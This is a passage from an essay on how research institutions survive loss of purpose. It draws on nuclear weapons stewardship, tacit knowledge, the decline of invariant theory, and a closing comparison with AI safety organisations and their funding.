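- *Material repair* changes physical things. Engineers replaced ageing parts in warheads and built powerful X-ray machines, lasers and supercomputers to study explosions they could no longer set off.
- *Institutional repair* changes organisations and rules. Each year the laboratory directors now have to report formally on whether the weapons are safe and reliable.
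- *Discursive repair* changes how people justify what they do. Designers used to say that a weapon worked because they had tested one like it. Now they had to say that it worked because they understood the physics.

The laboratories managed all three in a programme called Stockpile Stewardship. Politicians who wanted to ban nuclear tests could support it because it made tests unnecessary, and so could those who wanted a strong deterrent, because it kept the weapons and the people who understood them. The laboratories got billions of dollars a year and some of the most interesting machines in physics.

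The Reliable Replacement Warhead, which Congress first funded for 2005, did much worse. It was meant to replace old warheads with a new design that would be easier to make and would never need a test. To argue for it, supporters had to say that confidence in the old weapons would decline if engineers kept replacing parts, which weakened the laboratories' claim that stewardship worked. In 2006, independent scientific advisers reviewed the laboratories' research on plutonium and concluded that the cores of most weapons should last at least a century. Opponents also argued that a country building new warheads would find it hard to persuade others not to. Congress refused to pay for the programme in 2008, and the Obama administration dropped it.

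In Sims and Henke's terms, the new warhead was a material repair, but it lacked a story that both sides could accept. The laboratories survived anyway through the programme expected to bring the least visible change.

### Skills that fade without practice

One argument for keeping the weapons laboratories busy is that the work preserves *tacit knowledge*, the kind people learn by doing and can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used interviews with weapons scientists to argue that designing a bomb depends heavily on tacit judgement. Computer programs only approximate an explosion, and designers learned from tests how far to trust them. If a whole generation never designs or tests a weapon, that judgement may be lost. Nuclear weapons would then be, to an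 important extent, "uninvented", and a country that wanted them would have to do much of the inventing again.

MacKenzie and Spinardi supported this with the history of later bomb programmes. The Soviet Union had detailed descriptions of the American plutonium bomb from spies, and still needed about four years of full-scale effort to explode a copy in 1949. Several British scientists had worked on the original at Los Alamos, yet Britain took more than five years after its government decided to build a bomb. The Manhattan Project had taken about three years. These comparisons are weaker than they look, because both countries also had to build factories to make plutonium, which they would have needed to do however much they knew.

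A later case supports the argument better. In the 2000s, engineers needed to make more of a secret material called Fogbank for a submarine warhead. The factory had closed, few of the people who had run it were still there, and GAO found in 2009 that the government had kept few records of the process. Relearning it delayed the work by at least a year. When the engineers reproduced the old method, the product still wasn't right. Los Alamos later explained that an impurity in one of the original ingredients was essential, and that modern purification removed it. The original makers hadn't known, even tacitly, that the impurity mattered, so better records of what they knew would not have been enough.

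Sims and Henke point out that the claim that skills fade was very useful to the people making it, though they don't deny that skills can fade. If only experienced designers have weapons knowledge, the government has to keep paying them and giving them interesting work, even when it wants no new weapons. Outsiders can't easily check a warning that skills are disappearing, because the only people qualified to judge it are the ones who would lose their jobs.

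Fogbank shows that the warning can be both self-interested and true. A sponsor could test whether it is true with practical exercises, such as asking a young team to remake an old component from the records and having a retired engineer mark the result. Discovering a gap this way would do much less harm than discovering it during an emergency.

#### What stewardship kept

*From Stewardship to Transformation* (Roberts, 2025), a collection of essays mostly by the directors of the three weapons laboratories, concludes that the government reorganised the system after the Cold War to maintain existing weapons, and did not renew it to design and produce new ones in quantity. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, writes that the system has restarted production of plutonium cores but still has to expand it significantly.

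Besides losing factories, the laboratories risk losing expertise. Budil calls keeping knowledge a significant challenge because the people who designed and built the present weapons are retiring. Her remedies include detailed digital records of how workers make each part, and small, frequent updates to weapons instead of a complete redesign every few decades, so that production skills stay in use.

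The directors are asking for money, so Sims and Henke's caution applies to them too. But the loss of plutonium core production, unlike any loss of good judgement, is easy to confirm by counting. The main factory for the cores, Rocky Flats in Colorado, made over a thousand in some years before it stopped in 1989. A later law required the government to be able to make 80 a year by 2030, and officials have admitted that they will miss that date.

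Ritchie, in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that a country that wants to give up nuclear weapons for good should aim to "unmake" the whole system behind them, including the tacit knowledge. On this view, the loss that a laboratory director fears is a large part of the purpose of disarmament.

Mathematicians face a similar problem without any secrecy. More than 100 of them worked for over 30 years to classify the *finite simple groups*, the basic building blocks of much of algebra. They declared the proof complete in 1981, when it ran to between 5,000 and 10,000 pages across hundreds of articles. Steingart's *A Group Theory of Group Theory* emphasises that the techniques depended on close teaching and contact in person, so mathematicians might lose the ability to understand the proof even though any good library holds it. Several of those who understood it best have since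 spent decades writing a shorter version while they still could.

### Invariant theory

When a research field has no building or budget of its own, its survival depends almost entirely on whether people keep joining it. In *The Death of a Mathematical Theory* (1966) and *The Last Invariant Theorists* (1967), the sociologist Charles Fisher studied a field whose specialists had nearly died out.

An *invariant* is a quantity that stays the same when someone rewrites an expression in new variables. For example, take x² + 3xy + y². Square the middle coefficient and subtract four times the product of the other two, which gives 9 − 4 = 5. Now replace x by x + y. The expression becomes x² + 5xy + 5y², and the same calculation gives 25 − 20 = 5. (This works for any replacement that doesn't stretch or shrink areas.)

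Kogan's *Invariants* (2023) dates invariant theory from a paper that Arthur Cayley published in 1845. For decades mathematicians calculated the invariants of more and more complicated expressions, often by hand over many pages. *About Gordan's algorithm for binary forms* (2014) recounts the main success of this approach. In 1868 Paul Gordan, the "King of invariant theory", proved that for any such expression in two variables, a finite list is enough to generate all the invariants and their close relatives, and his proof showed how to find the list. In 1890 David Hilbert proved a much more general result, but his proof didn't show how to find such a list.

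The dates don't fit well with the common claim among mathematicians that Hilbert killed invariant theory by solving its central problem. *Undergraduate algebra in nineteenth-century Oxford* (2017) recounts that questions on invariants first appeared in Oxford examinations in the early 1880s, and that the subject was a major part of the course by the end of the century, a decade after Hilbert's proof. *Spherical harmonics, invariant theory and Maxwell's poles* (2008) puts the end of the subject's best period as late as the first quarter of the twentieth century. Nobody had refuted the theory, and specialists still had plenty of invariants to calculate.

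Fisher's explanation was that they failed to produce successors. In Britain many of them had no doctoral students, and some had no university post. Alfred Young, one of the most gifted, was a parish priest in an Essex village for about thirty years. In Germany, Gordan's best-known student, Emmy Noether, wrote her thesis on invariants in 1907, then gave up long calculations and became one of the founders of modern abstract algebra. Clever young mathematicians had more exciting things to work on, and as they chose other subjects, fewer people remained to teach invariant theory to the next generation.

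Fisher argued that an outsider who blames the old theory's decline on its quality, saying the young left because it was tedious and no longer important, has only taken the opponents' side. Whether a theory is unimportant, or "too computational", is exactly what its supporters and opponents disagree about. He thought that such arguments end, in effect, when one of the groups disappears. He also noticed that scientists seldom think about the need for students and an audience unless their field is rising, declining or under attack.

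Fisher's grasp of the mathematics is open to question. A reviewer of *The death of a mathematical theory* complained that it misunderstood the subject on many essential points and contained no sociology, which Fisher had kept for the second paper. If he misjudged which problems remained, he could easily have underrated the intellectual reasons for leaving the field.

A lack of jobs can push people out of a field. In a 1999 contribution to the mailing-list discussion *The Evolution of Mathematical Theories*, a mathematician described moving from invariant theory to discrete geometry, another field that some people considered dead. Their choice of fields had drastically reduced the number of universities that would consider hiring them. They could make that choice because their teaching job did not require research, and they were partly attracted to discrete geometry because there were people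 in the same city to work with.

Fisher also announced the death of invariant theory at a bad time. In 1965, a year before Fisher's first paper, David Mumford published *Geometric Invariant Theory*, which took up ideas from Hilbert's work of the 1890s and became a standard tool in geometry. Since then, computers have made the old calculations practical, and people have used invariants in coding, computer-aided design and pattern recognition. The 2014 paper goes back to Gordan's own method, almost 150 years after he published it.

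So the results and methods lasted in print, but the people who specialised in them almost disappeared, and the field had never had an organisation. Fisher also mentions mathematical logic, which kept its researchers after losing its main goal. Hilbert had hoped to prove that mathematics was complete and free of contradiction, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that Hilbert's programme could not succeed. Logicians carried on because they had many other questions to answer.

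### Which AI safety groups resemble these bodies

AI safety groups have fewer of the things that kept these organisations going. The national laboratories had land, machines that took years to build, and governments that paid for both. The March of Dimes had volunteers all over the country. AI safety groups differ a great deal from one another, but most could fit in one office and rent their computing power.

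Government institutes are the closest equivalent to a national laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute has a state budget and a purpose that ministers can widen. In February 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. A few months later its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These changes resemble the early layering at SLAC, where new work was added to the old. But neither institute has a machine comparable to an accelerator, and much of their work depends on companies letting them test models. A government that lost interest could close its institute without the embarrassment of abandoning a large facility.

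Safety teams inside AI companies work close to valuable machines but don't control them. At SLAC, the scientists with the stronger claim on the accelerator benefited from its conversion, and the particle physicists eventually lost that claim. A safety team starts with a weaker claim, because managers can use the same chips to train or sell a product the next day. OpenAI's Superalignment team was promised a share of the company's computing power and lasted ten months. OpenAI continued without the team and kept its chips, and a historian of the company would count that as a success.

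Independent nonprofits such as Redwood Research, FAR.AI and Epoch AI resemble the March of Dimes more in legal form than in how they raise money. The polio charity could keep most of its donors when it changed its purpose because no single donor mattered very much. Much of the money for independent AI safety research comes from one couple, so several groups could close if that couple changed their minds. But it is easier to persuade one foundation that a new purpose is worthwhile than to persuade three million households. MIRI turned from research to policy without any machines, but it had money in reserve and a small staff.

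The history of invariant theory is most relevant to groups that work mainly on theory. If only a few dozen people study agent foundations, and universities offer them almost no jobs, the field could disappear without anyone showing that it was mistaken. Even a successful group can disappear this way. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and where Toby Ord worked, closed in April 2024, when interest in AI risk was higher than ever and no forecast date had passed. According to its closing statement, the university's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Many of its researchers had already moved to other organisations, and its papers are still in use.

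Even without an accelerator, a small group can do as DESY and SLAC did and find outside users before it needs them. Epoch AI's data on computing power is useful to economists and investors who have no view about AI taking over. A team that tests models for hidden behaviour could also test the software that hospitals buy. If AGI came to seem twenty years away, those users would still want the work, and the groups would keep some of their people and methods together.

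The risk is that paying users end up deciding what the group works on. A team that gets most of its income from routine hospital checks may find, five years later, that nobody has worked on hidden behaviour since the contract began. SLAC's particle physicists could accept losing their ring because CERN was continuing their research. If no other group is studying how to tell whether a powerful AI is deceiving people, that research stops when a safety group gives it up for steadier work, even if the group keeps its staff and name.
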